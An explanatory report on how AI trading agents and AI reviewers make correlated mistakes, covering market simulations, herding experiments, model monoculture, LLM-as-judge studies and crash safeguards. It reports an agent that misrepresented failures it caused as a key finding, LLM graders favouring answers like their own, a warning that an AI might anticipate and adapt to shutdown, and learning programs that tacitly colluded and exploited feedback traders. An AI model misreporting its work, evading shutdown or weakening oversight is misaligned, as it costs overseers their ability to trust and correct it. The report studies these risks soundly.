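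More capable models had more similar residuals. A pair's average ability, measured by a test of knowledge and reasoning or by users' ratings, explained roughly half of the variation in correlation between pairs. Whether the two models came from the same company made no statistically significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more companies would not address the main cause of the similarity.

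That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The article's text mentions seven models, but its appendix lists eight, two from each of four companies. Any seven of those eight include only three pairs in which both models come from the same company, which is too few to rule out a large effect. Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model can strongly affect the result.

Two models' residuals can be correlated even when neither model is making a mistake, as when both buy because analysts are optimistic and the analysts are right. Averaging five answers also removes some of the randomness in each model's decisions, so two agents that each decide once would probably be less alike than 0.48 suggests.

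Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, set up a prediction market in which copies of one small model bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies counted as about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 66 to 70 percent of the time whether it had 5 traders or 40, which was no better than one copy working alone.

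In a separate test of four models from different developers, the correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. Ten traders with a correlation of 0.40 are equivalent to 2.2 independent traders. Using different models therefore helps, but much less than one might expect from the number of developers.

Begin and colleagues traced part of the similarity to *preference training*, in which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers that raters prefer. They compared two sizes of an openly published model before and after this step. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the smaller model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the larger one. The larger model's accuracy also rose, from 68 to 78 percent, so its developer would have had little reason to skip the step. The questions were about popular misconceptions, though, and models may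 agree more on those than on the value of a company.

The closest evidence for real stocks comes from *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026), which collected daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek separately from February to November 2026. They covered 24 large companies, mostly in technology. When all three models gave a Buy or Sell call on the same stock on the same day, all three calls were Buy 97 percent of the time in calm markets and 96 percent after the market had fallen. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, and a majority vote was right about as often as a single model.

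The 0.96 mostly reflects the models' agreement, because if all three recommend buying, they must be right or wrong together. The comparison also covers fewer than 200 cases and leaves out recommendations to hold. Of all DeepSeek's recommendations, 27.5 percent were to sell, compared with 1.8 percent of Claude's, so the models were less alike than the unanimous cases suggest.

Portfolio insurers sold when prices fell in 1987, whereas these models mostly kept recommending purchases. Investors who followed the models' advice would steady prices in an ordinary dip, but they would also end up owning the same stocks, as the quant funds did in 2007.

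### Markets made of similar traders

Ross and colleagues then put AI traders into a simulated market for one stock. The stock's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through each run and dropped to 90 after two thirds. Each run combined copies of a single model with *noise traders*, who buy and sell at random.

The price stayed closer to the stock's true value as AI traders replaced more of the noise traders. With only AI traders, the average gap between price and true value was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet was the most capable of the three, but it traded most cautiously and so corrected mispricing the least. Agreement among the agents helped because they all saw a roughly accurate estimate of the stock's value.

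In another version, every agent also read eight comments each round claiming that this estimate was 25 to 30 percent too high. Pricing errors now grew as AI traders replaced noise traders. With only AI traders, the errors were five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. The share of trades that pushed the price toward its true value was 68 percent for Gemini, 54 percent for Haiku and 42 percent for Sonnet. With harmless commentary, the share had been 100 percent for all three.

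The false comments told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly tested whether they would follow instructions. It had no human group for comparison, and people who read only bad news might have sold too. The results come from three models and three runs per setting. Ross and colleagues showed that capable models resemble each other and that copies of one model can go wrong together, but they never mixed models in one market, so they did not test whether different capable models would also go wrong together.

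The simulation also had no traders who knew the comments were false and had money to trade against them. Alsahli (2026), *AI Herding, Retail Investors, and New Sources of Alpha*, expects small investors who use the same chatbots to make the same mistakes, and professional stock pickers to profit from them. The professionals' trades would limit the mispricing if they had enough money and did not rely on the same models. The first condition was not met in August 2007, when the investors best able to spot the bargains were short of money.

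Wang and Saxena tested three newer models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, and all three sold an entire position after reading one fake headline. They also sold everything after reading the fake press release that cost the technology company Emulex $2.2 billion of its market value in 16 minutes in 2000. In a simulated market based on these decisions, the headline caused a crash in every run with 400 agents. The agents failed to recognize that the headline was fake, and they sold at the same time.

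A crash could also get worse without false news. When Wang and Saxena added 400 agents whose model sold when prices fell, a simulated crash grew from 9.2 percent to 17.3 percent. Each 1 percent fall led to sales that caused a further fall of about 0.47 percent (the feedback multiplier k), close to the rough estimate of 0.5 for 1987. The match is probably a coincidence, because the result depends on how many agents the simulation includes and how much each one holds. In the headline test, each agent also sold everything in one order, and all the orders arrived at nearly the same time, whereas real investors' sales would be more spread out.

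### Experiments in which AI agents herd less than people

Hansen and Lee (2025), two Federal Reserve economists, got a more reassuring result in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals. Each trader gets a private signal, a clue about whether an asset is worth a lot or a little, and can see what earlier traders did. A trader *herds* by ignoring the signal and following the others.

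Hansen and Lee used four language models. Depending on the version of the experiment, the AI agents' decisions matched their private signals 61 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. They set their own signals aside because of earlier trades in at most 9 percent of decisions, compared with about 20 percent for people. When they did, they usually traded against the trend instead of joining it.

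The agents relied too much on their own signals, since other people's trades also contain information. When Hansen and Lee added instructions on how to maximize profit, the agents sometimes followed earlier trades when that was profitable, but they still tended not to herd. A bank would probably give its trading agents similar instructions.

Hansen and Lee also changed the colors of the signals, which were neutral in the original experiment. Using green for good news and red for bad made little difference, but when they swapped the two, the models made very few rational decisions, even though the instructions explained what each color meant. Agents that share this weakness would pass a test for herding and could still all make the same wrong trade.

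Henning and colleagues (2025) also found calm markets in *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*. Their AI traders usually kept prices near the asset's true value, in a setting where people tend to produce bubbles and crashes. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) found that markets of older models responded to prices much as human markets do, but the traders' strategies varied less. Hansen and Lee also mention Alejandro Lopez-Lira's simulated stock market of language models. He proposes using such markets to test what would happen under different conditions.

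### It depends on the model, and on the company it keeps

Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models in a market where expectations feed on themselves. Six traders forecast the price of an asset for 50 rounds, and the price in each round is

(average forecast + 3) ÷ 1.05.

The asset pays a dividend of 3 per round and the interest rate is 5 percent, so its true value is 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60. The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60, but it rises to 98 if everyone forecasts 100, which makes the optimistic forecast appear nearly right.

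In an earlier experiment, groups of people produced bubbles in five of six such markets. Saxena and colleagues counted a market as having a bubble if the price stayed above 300, five times the true value, for at least three rounds. Four of the models produced a bubble in every run, a fifth did so in 40 percent of runs, and the other ten never did. Models from one company can behave very differently, since OpenAI's o3 produced a bubble in every run and its GPT-5 Mini in none.

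Markets made up of copies of a single model nearly always behaved the same way from run to run, but markets that mixed six different models were unpredictable. About half of 50 mixed runs with the same setup had a bubble, although only two of the six models produced bubbles when trading only with copies of themselves. Some runs stayed calm for 25 rounds before prices rose sharply.

This is partly because the better models adapted. Saxena and colleagues put GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash into a market with five copies of a bubble-prone model. Both began by forecasting 60, the correct value but a poor forecast of the price, and then switched to following the trend. Gemini tried to predict the others' forecasts. It earned more than GPT-5 Mini, and its markets had faster bubbles, while GPT-5 Mini slowed bubbles down.

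So mixing models does not guarantee a stable market, and a model that behaves well among its own copies may not behave well among other models. These results come from one mixed group and a very simple market. Some of the advanced models also recognized the original experiment from their training data, although none could recall how high prices rose in its bubbles.

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, found far more imitation than Hansen and Lee did. They had agents based on 13 models recommend songs from a list of 48, judging by titles and lyrics. Some agents could see how often earlier agents had recommended each song. By a statistical measure of distance, seeing these counts shifted the agents' choices from their independent ones about nine times as far as in a similar experiment with people. When the list also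 ranked songs by popularity, the shift was about four times as large as for people. The comparison is loose because the people could listen to the music. More capable models were less easily swayed, and GPT-5 came close to the human result when the list was ranked.

### Why the results differ

Some of the conflict is about what counts as herding. If two AI investors read the same profit warning and both sell, without knowing what the other is doing, neither has herded in Hansen and Lee's sense, but the market still receives two sell orders. Hansen and Lee gave each agent its own signal, so their agents had different reasons to trade, whereas those of Ross and colleagues had the same reason. Hansen and Lee also said that they were not studying the risk of many investors using the same model.

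Agents also seem more likely to imitate others when they have nothing better to go on. Hansen and Lee's agents had a clue of known reliability. In the song experiment, the popularity counts were among the few facts available, because a song has no correct value. For an investor, judging a young company with no profits may be more like the song experiment than the trading one.

The two findings about capability are also compatible. Better models may copy others less because they rely more on their own analyses, even as those analyses become more similar. That would reduce bubbles in which investors buy because others are buying, but it would not protect a market from a mistake that all the analyses share.

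*Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) adds a reason to expect such mistakes to move prices quickly. Its AI traders expected recent price trends to continue, as people often do, but acted on their beliefs much more consistently than people, who often think stocks will fall and do nothing about it. In October 1987, it helped that some pension funds put off selling. Agents that always act on their conclusions would remove delays like these.

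Together, the experiments suggest that AI investors will trade alike mainly because they have the same model and the same information, and less because they copy one another. The biggest unknown is how much of their information real investors would have in common. News and company reports are public, but investors differ in what they own, how much they have borrowed and when they need their money.

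### Speculators who exploit predictable investors

AI traders can also profit from other investors' predictability. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji study programs that learn by trial and error, a method called *reinforcement learning*. These programs are not language models. Each one stores an estimate of the profit from each action in each situation, and updates it after every trade.

In one set of simulations that Goldstein describes, programs with private information about an asset learned, without communicating, to trade less aggressively than competition would require, and all of them earned more as a result. In some markets, each program had learned that trading more aggressively would set off aggressive trading by the others. In markets with a lot of random trading, the programs had stopped using aggressive strategies after a few bad results, which Goldstein and his colleagues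 call "artificial stupidity". In both cases, prices contained less information and the market was less liquid.

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a later version in which the programs could plan ahead. The market also contained *feedback traders*, who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall. The programs learned to start a price movement together, let the feedback traders extend it, and then close their positions.

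Speculators can profit from feedback traders, who buy when the price rises and sell when it falls. Suppose a stock is worth $100 and, as in Pedersen's example, each share bought or sold moves the price by $1. The speculators buy 4 shares at an average of $102, which raises the price to $104. The feedback traders then buy 6 shares at an average of $107, which raises it to $110. The speculators sell their 4 shares at an average of $108, making $24 and lowering the price to $106. The feedback traders then sell their 6 shares at an average of $103, losing $24 and returning the price to $100.

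The same scheme can also start with a sale. Portfolio insurers were feedback traders, and some institutions apparently sold ahead of them in October 1987. Those institutions understood the strategy, whereas Dou's programs learned the scheme through practice. If many AI investors used a trend-following model, speculators could target them next, and could worsen the damage without using the same model.

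These results depend on a few large speculators, strong feedback trading, and other traders with too little money to correct the price. Goldstein argues that experiments with AI carry over to real markets better than experiments with people, because the programs have no awareness of being in a laboratory. But a program that learns by trial and error learns from the market it trades in, and a real market has many more participants, who also change their behavior.

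### Is there any evidence from live markets?

No study has yet shown AI investors selling together in a real market. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research on AI trading agents and found mixed evidence on herding. None of the studies it reviewed measured herding in live trading by agents.

The closest evidence is indirect. Zhang cites a study which found that orders for shares in hard-to-analyze companies became more one-sided after ChatGPT launched. We would expect this if more investors were getting the same answers from the same models. But one-sided orders can be purchases as well as sales, and investors' behavior may have changed for other reasons.

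Between October 7 and November 20, 2026, the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, lost 19.7 percent, and Nvidia's shares lost 47.1 percent. In Zhang's records, Claude kept recommending mostly purchases. Gemini did much the same until the last month, while DeepSeek moved toward selling. The three models did not all turn to selling at once, at least in the answers they gave to one person's system.

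Nobody knows what other users' agents did in those weeks. Investigators in 1987 knew which institutions used portfolio insurance. To check whether AI investors sold together, investigators today would need to know which model was behind each order in the trading records, and researchers do not have that information.

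## Does one AI model catch another's mistakes?

AI investors that trade alike would do less damage if someone caught their mistakes before the orders went out. Suppose a fund's AI model reads a company's annual report and values the shares at $50, but misses a note saying that the company's largest customer is leaving next year, which makes the shares worth only $35. The fund's risk desk may have its own model review the proposed purchase. The seller might be another fund whose model has also valued the company, and that fund should be glad to sell at $45 if its model accounted for the note.

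The risk desk's model reads the first model's reasoning, which may sway it. The other fund's model starts from the annual report, so it has a better chance of catching the customer's departure. But if all three models are the same, or overlook the same things, neither check will help much.

### How often both miss

Take two models that each get a share p of cases wrong. The chance that both get the same case wrong is

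p² + ρ × p × (1 − p),

where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. To see why, score each model 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both are wrong, so its average is the chance of a joint miss. The average of a product equals the product of the averages, here p², plus the covariance. A score that is 1 with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), so the covariance is ρp(1 − p).

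The table shows the results when each model is wrong 10 percent of the time.

| Correlation of mistakes (ρ) | Both miss | Share of the first model's mistakes that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

In 1,000 company reports, the first model makes 100 mistakes. An equally accurate reviewer catches 90 of them if its errors are independent of the first model's, but only 36 if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.6.

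### How alike are the mistakes?

Kim and colleagues found that two models often chose the same wrong answer in a set of 71 models. They also compared 349 models on 12,032 questions, most of which had ten possible answers. When two of these models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random guesses. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

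These percentages measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, whereas ρ measures whether they are wrong on the same cases. Investors need to know both. If one model values a company far too high and another far too low, investors can at least see that the models disagree and look again.

The resume experiment by Kim and colleagues is closer to valuing a company, because it has no answer key. Twenty models rated how well job applicants suited various jobs, and the researchers compared the ratings with human ones. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers counted any difference from the human rating as a model's error, so a human's mistake appeared as an error shared by both models.

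Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reduced this problem by treating the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula for counting independent investors, the nine models were worth 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs. Kohli calculated that independent models with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one pair.

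A majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best model alone. On two other sets of questions, the best model beat the vote by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. Even when all nine models agreed, their answer was wrong 9 percent of the time. Weighting the votes more cleverly barely helped.

People disagreed about many of Kohli's sentence pairs, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings. Company valuations are often debatable too, but a fund eventually finds out whether it paid too much.

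Other evidence points to much lower correlations. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had newer models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic check AI agents' work against lists of requirements. On average, the models' errors overlapped by only 16 percent for research tasks and 21 percent for coding. If overlap means the errors both models made as a share of all errors either made, and each model is wrong a tenth of the time, ρ is about 0.2 to 0.3. A reviewing model would then catch about 70 percent of the first model's mistakes.

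The difference may exist because a list of requirements specifies exactly what the reviewer should look for. In that study, many errors came from judging a requirement too strictly or too generously, and the models differed in which of these errors they tended to make. An investor's reviewer usually has no such list, and a list would include "check whether the largest customer is leaving" only if its writer had already thought of that possibility.

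### When one model grades another

A reviewer also has to recognize a mistake in work that may look convincing. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models grade the answers of 39 others to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. They first measured how alike each pair of models was on a multiple-choice version of the questions:

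similarity = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The correction matters because two accurate models often agree by both being right. On a yes-or-no test, two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time agree on 82 percent of questions. Two models with the same accuracy that agree on 91 percent have a similarity of 0.5, because 91 is halfway between 82 and 100.

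All nine graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67 percent of the answers from a large Meta Llama model, even though the small Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version (41 percent versus 51 percent).

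This favoritism can arise without brand loyalty, because a grader with no answer key has to compare answers with its own. If it would have made the same mistake, it marks the mistake as correct.

*Verification Mirage* (2026) found a similar pattern in questions about medical images. Six models judged their own and one another's wrong answers without being told which model wrote each one. Even after adjusting for how often each model accepted wrong answers in general and how persuasive each model's wrong answers were, models were more likely to accept their own. So hiding the author's name from the risk desk's model does not solve the problem.

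Models also favor their own work when it is no better than the alternative. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared pairs of answers whose quality scores differed by at most a quarter of a point out of ten. Among 20 models, the more capable ones were often as biased toward their own answers as the less capable ones, and sometimes more. Two other AI models assigned the quality scores, which is a weakness, but three human experts agreed with the resulting pairings in about 80 percent of difficult cases. A different version of a model may also be biased toward that model's answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested four models built on Qwen and found signs that they favored one another in nine of 12 comparisons.

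The research group Epoch AI has tested current models on its own staff's work. In one experiment described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues write that a person still has to evaluate work like this and fix each mistake. Newer models did no better, and none of the six tested in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) met Epoch's standard for employees.

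The least encouraging result comes from software. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten current models each reviewed 1,090 wrong pieces of code and 1,090 correct ones written for the same requests. Seven of the models accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong code. The other three were stricter, but they also rejected 41 to 58 percent of the correct code. Each model accepted the correct version and rejected the wrong one in only 4 to 19 percent of the pairs. Random guessing would do this in 25 percent of pairs, though it would also accept the wrong version and reject the correct one in another 25 percent.

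These cases were difficult because the wrong code came from capable models that had relied on a false assumption, and the reviewers had limited information to spot it. But the fund in the example also makes a false assumption, about its company's largest customer. A strict reviewer would not help the fund much either, because managers will soon ignore the risk desk's model if it blocks half of all good trades.

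### A better model can leave everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that everyone who uses a shared model can end up worse off, even if the model is more accurate than their own judgment and there is no crash or other unusual event. They wrote about employers choosing job applicants, but the argument also applies to two funds that each want to buy one private company from the same list. The funds choose in random order. Each can rank the companies using its own analysts or an algorithm that gives every user the same ranking.

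Suppose the algorithm is exactly as accurate as the analysts. If both funds use it, the fund that chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice. If that fund uses its own analysts instead, it gets their first choice when that is still available, which is usually better than a second choice. Otherwise it gets their second choice, which is just as good on average as the algorithm's. So a separate ranking has some value even if it is no more accurate.

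As the algorithm becomes more accurate, it reaches a point where the gain in accuracy exactly makes up for the loss of a separate opinion. A fund whose rival uses the algorithm then has no reason to prefer either method. Yet both funds would do better if neither used the algorithm, because a rival with a better ranking is more likely to take the best company first. If the algorithm improves slightly beyond this point, each fund gains by using it whatever the other does. Both therefore adopt it and do worse than they did with their analysts.

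The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small, about 4 percent in one and about 0.2 percent in another with three employers and four applicants. If the algorithm is accurate enough, everyone gains from sharing it. Under some assumptions about how rankings go wrong, sharing makes no difference, or even helps when the algorithm is no better than the alternative.

Later work on hiring also suggests modest losses. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the harm from shared advice and concludes that sharing does not seem to pose a grave risk in the kind of market it studied. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that losses stay modest if firms can choose whether to use the shared algorithm. It adds that one algorithm could combine many independent estimates and do as well as a market of different algorithms.

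That last argument depends on combining independent estimates, and Kohli's nine models provided only about two. The hiring results also leave out borrowing and forced sales, which caused much of the damage in 2007. The comparison fits public stocks less well than private companies, because two funds can both buy shares in the same listed company, although each pushes up the price for the other.

### Getting a more useful second look

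Better models help even if their mistakes become more alike. Suppose two older models are each wrong 10 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.4 between their errors, and two newer ones are each wrong 5 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.7. Both older models are wrong in 4.6 percent of cases, and both newer ones in 3.6 percent. A fund should prefer the newer pair, mainly because each model makes fewer mistakes. A newer model reviewing its partner's work catches fewer than 30 percent of the mistakes, compared with 54 percent for an older one.

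These correlations are made up, but the direction is realistic. Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. They also found that large graders were less influenced than most small ones by their similarity to the model they were grading. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that stronger models were worse at checking their own solutions but better at checking those of other model families. On that evidence, a fund with a strong model gets more from a strong reviewer of a different family than from a second copy of its own model.

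Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared reviews by one model with reviews by two, using 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that contained 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7 percent of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4, from another developer, found 56.7 percent. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so some of the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from a third developer did no better than the original model.

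So the same model can catch slips on a second pass. However, the errors were planted rather than made by the model, so catching them reveals little about its blind spots. Song also could not confirm that all the records of same-model reviews were unedited. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40 percent of the errors.

Reviewing in a new conversation made little difference. On Song's measure of accuracy in finding errors, reviews scored 28.6 percent in a fresh session and 27.1 percent in the original one, a gap that could easily be chance. Song's earlier paper, *Cross-Context Review* (2026), found that a fresh session had a clearer advantage over asking the model to review its work twice in the same session. Repeated reviews mostly seem to add false alarms.

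Giving models different instructions has mixed results. Yang and colleagues reduced models' preference for their own answers by 31.5 percent on average by asking them to compare qualities such as accuracy and depth separately. But Kohli's nine models were still equivalent to only two to two and a half independent ones after the task was reworded. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of models that look for false citations, found that similarly strict models tended to make the same errors, so combining them added little independent evidence. Telling one reviewer to be stricter would make its verdicts differ more from the others', but the software experiment shows that a stricter reviewer is not necessarily better at identifying which work is wrong.

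A check that does not rely on a language model's judgement is more promising. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) used inexpensive software to test claims in models' mathematical reasoning as the models wrote it. The software found a problem in 22 to 72 percent of the wrong answers, depending on the model. A fund could similarly recalculate a company's debt from its accounts. That would catch an arithmetic mistake, but not an overly optimistic view of whether a new product will sell.

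Using two different methods can help too. *Opt-Verifier* (2026) checked equations that models wrote for planning problems, using one method to examine the structure of the equations and another to examine the solution. The first method caught 67 percent of errors in the constraints, such as a missing budget limit, and the second caught 79 percent. Only 7 percent of these errors would get past both methods if their misses were unrelated, but we can't tell from the separate figures whether they are.

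Different knowledge may matter most. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller models that had already been trained for the task. The larger models improved more when their initial mistakes differed from those of the smaller models, and on average they ended up more accurate than the smaller models. So a less capable source can still help if it knows different things. For an investor, that source might be a supplier who has heard that a company is losing its largest customer. But none of these experiments involved investing, and a fund can't assume that a reviewer that finds errors in code will find them in a valuation.

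### How far the comparison with 2007 goes

In August 2007, the rival quant funds that should have bought the falling stocks already owned them. Funds that share an AI model could similarly fail to catch each other's mistakes, because the fund that should disagree with a valuation would have reached the same one.

The quant funds' losses appeared within days because prices moved as soon as somebody closed a large portfolio. But a reviewer's mistake may not lead anyone to sell at first. If several funds' models overlook the departing customer, the funds buy and the price rises toward $50, which seems to confirm that they were right. They have no loss to investigate until the company announces that the customer has left, and by then many funds may own the shares.

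Spare cash would have helped correct prices in 2007 by letting rival funds buy stocks that really were cheap. But funds that all overvalue the same company would use it to buy more of that company's shares, making the mispricing worse.

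## Which measures would make joint failures less likely?

The right remedy depends on why investors fail together. A trading halt gives buyers time to arrive, but it helps little if the buyers' models contain the same error as the sellers'.

### Trading halts

After the 1987 crash, the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms recommended *circuit breakers*, rules agreed in advance that limit price moves or stop trading, for stocks, futures and options together. During a pause, firms could settle their payments and check that everyone was solvent, and exchanges could publish the imbalance of orders to attract value investors. Managers who knew that trading might stop would also be less likely to believe they could sell huge amounts quickly, so fewer might adopt a strategy like portfolio insurance.

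The task force acknowledged that trading halts can trap investors who want to sell, but argued that trading had broken down in 1987 anyway, through late orders, jammed phones and improvised halts.

American exchanges adopted circuit breakers in October 1988. At first, a 250-point fall in the Dow stopped trading for an hour, and a 400-point fall stopped it for two. Since 2013, the rules have used the S&P 500's fall from the previous day's close:

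| Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later |
| 13% | The same again |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The 7 percent halt took effect on four days in March 2020, three times within minutes of the opening. Trading resumed on schedule each time. The S&P 500 closed down 7.6 percent on March 9, 9.5 percent on March 12, 12.0 percent on March 16 and 5.2 percent on March 18. The halts did not stop prices from falling further on at least two of those days. They may have prevented larger losses, but we can't know what would have happened without them.

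Badly designed halts can do harm. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes if the market fell 5 percent and closed it for the rest of the day if the fall reached 7 percent. The thresholds were so close together that investors had reason to sell before the market shut. The market closed early on two of the first four days, and regulators then suspended the rule.

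A trading halt triggered by a fall in the index would not have started in August 2007. The S&P 500's largest one-day fall that week was 2.95 percent, well short of today's 7 percent threshold and the 10 percent threshold in force then. The quant funds lost money because stocks moved relative to one another, and such moves largely cancel out in an index.

Exchanges also pause trading in single stocks after sharp price moves, which seems better suited to a mistake about one company. But in Wang and Saxena's simulated market, this pause never started in 300 runs with a fake headline. Two controls outside the language model did prevent the crashes. One froze an agent's orders without waiting for the model to respond, and the other set a hard limit on losses. Wang and Saxena also reviewed 15 published trading-agent designs, and none described such a freeze. Seven had public code, and none of that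 code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model.

A loss limit that makes agents sell could recreate the problem of August 2007 if hundreds of them have the same limit, but one that only blocks new orders would not.

Regulators may not be able to shut down trading AI in a crisis. Danielsson (2025) warns in *AI and financial stability* that firms will depend on these systems to function, so turning them off might cause more disruption than leaving them on. He adds that an AI system might anticipate a shutdown and adapt to it.

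### Limits on borrowing

Margin rules act earlier than halts because they limit how much investors can borrow, and therefore how much they may have to sell. On October 19, 1987, a professional investor classed as a hedger could buy futures on $130,000 of stock with $7,500, but needed about $35,000 to buy the stock itself. The task force wanted futures margins closer to those for professional stock investors.

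Lower leverage would have helped the quant funds more than any halt. Over the three bad days of August 2007, Khandani and Lo's simulated fund lost about a quarter of its capital with leverage of 8 to 1, but less than 7 percent with leverage of 2 to 1. No fund or broker wanted to cut back alone, and a common rule would have solved that problem too. The drawback is that, in normal times, funds that borrow less also buy less when others need to sell. A borrowing limit also doesn't correct a valuation error shared by every fund's model, though it reduces forced sales when the error is discovered.

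### Who holds what, and which model decided

The task force also asked for records showing the time of every trade and the name of the ultimate customer. In 1987 the stock exchanges' records named only the brokers. Supervisors can now use order records to reconstruct what investors ordered and when, but only after the event.

Hedge funds' reports give supervisors more information about the risks building up. Since 2012, American hedge fund managers above a certain size have filed a confidential report called Form PF, which covers their funds' assets, borrowing and broad exposures. Large managers also publish a quarterly list of the American stocks they own, but not of those they have shorted.

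If Form PF had existed in 2007, it would have shown supervisors roughly how much the quant funds had borrowed, which nobody outside the industry knew. It probably would not have shown how far the funds' portfolios overlapped, because regular reports arrive weeks after the period they cover and do not list every stock a fund owns or has shorted.

No comparable record shows which AI model was used to decide a trade. European transaction reports include a code for any algorithm that made the decision, but each firm assigns its own codes, so two firms using the same language model would look unrelated.

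Adding the model's name would only partly fix this. Ren and colleagues point out that developers update the models they host, so the version a firm tested may not be the one now trading. An agent also stores beliefs in memory that can affect its orders days later, and it may make different decisions from the same inputs. Order records show what an agent did, but not why. Ren and colleagues found no study of trading agents that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision.

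*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) proposes a registry in which financial firms would list the AI systems they use for critical functions. It also recommends that authorities have their own AI, connected directly to the firms' systems. The authorities' AI could ask each firm's AI how it would respond to a shock or a central bank's action, add up the answers, and then ask again given the total. The Bank of England has run a similar exercise with firms, but more slowly and with only two rounds.

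Supervisors could ask firms' AI systems how they would trade in a hypothetical crisis, and could discover that a hundred firms all plan to sell to one another. That would have been useful in 1987, when the alternative was for portfolio insurers to volunteer their plans by announcing trades in advance. But an AI system's answer may not match what it does in a real crisis.

### Different models or different rules?

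A registry of models would be most useful if spreading investors across more models made a market safer. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether it does by simulating small investors whose AI agents manage their savings.

The simulated market has 20 stocks, whose underlying returns are shuffled blocks of real daily returns from 1990 to 2022. In the main version, the agents manage 5 percent of the market, and their trades move prices. This impact grows with the square root of their outstanding trades and fades by 5 percent a day as other investors step in.

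Each client's agent forms a view of every stock. Part of that view is shared by agents from all AI providers, part by agents from the same provider, and part is unique to the client. The agent then shifts money toward the stocks it prefers. It also runs an automatic risk check every day. Half the agents cut their stock holdings when volatility rises above a target, and 30 percent halve their holdings after the client has lost 15 percent from a peak. Clients talk to their agents more often after large market moves, which leads to more trading.

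Kohli first calculated how many independent opinions such clients have. The average correlation between two clients' views is

(1 − h) × [c + (1 − c) × H].

Here H is the chance that two clients use the same provider, c is the correlation between different providers' views, and h is the share of the variation in views that comes from each client's own circumstances. One provider had 80.5 percent of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which makes H about 0.66. Kohli took c = 0.48 from the experiment by Ross and colleagues and set h at 0.4. The correlation between two clients' views is then 0.49, so even a very large number of clients is equivalent to only about 1 ÷ 0.49, or two, independent investors. If no two clients shared a provider, that number would rise only to 3.5.

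The estimate of two independent investors depends heavily on h, which Kohli chose without measuring it. Elsewhere in the paper, h ranges from 0.2 to 0.9, and the same formula gives between 1.5 and 12 independent investors over that range.

Kohli then measured extreme market-wide selling by how far the agents' trades lowered the index in the worst 1 percent of five-day periods. The table shows how that drop changed under different preventive measures in otherwise identical runs.

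| Measure | Change in extreme selling |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | about 0% |
| Advice more specific to each client | +6% |
| Large random changes to each agent's views | +12% |
| Spreading trades over five days | −24% |
| Capping the agents' combined trades on heavy days | −35% |
| Varying the risk rules between clients | −52% |
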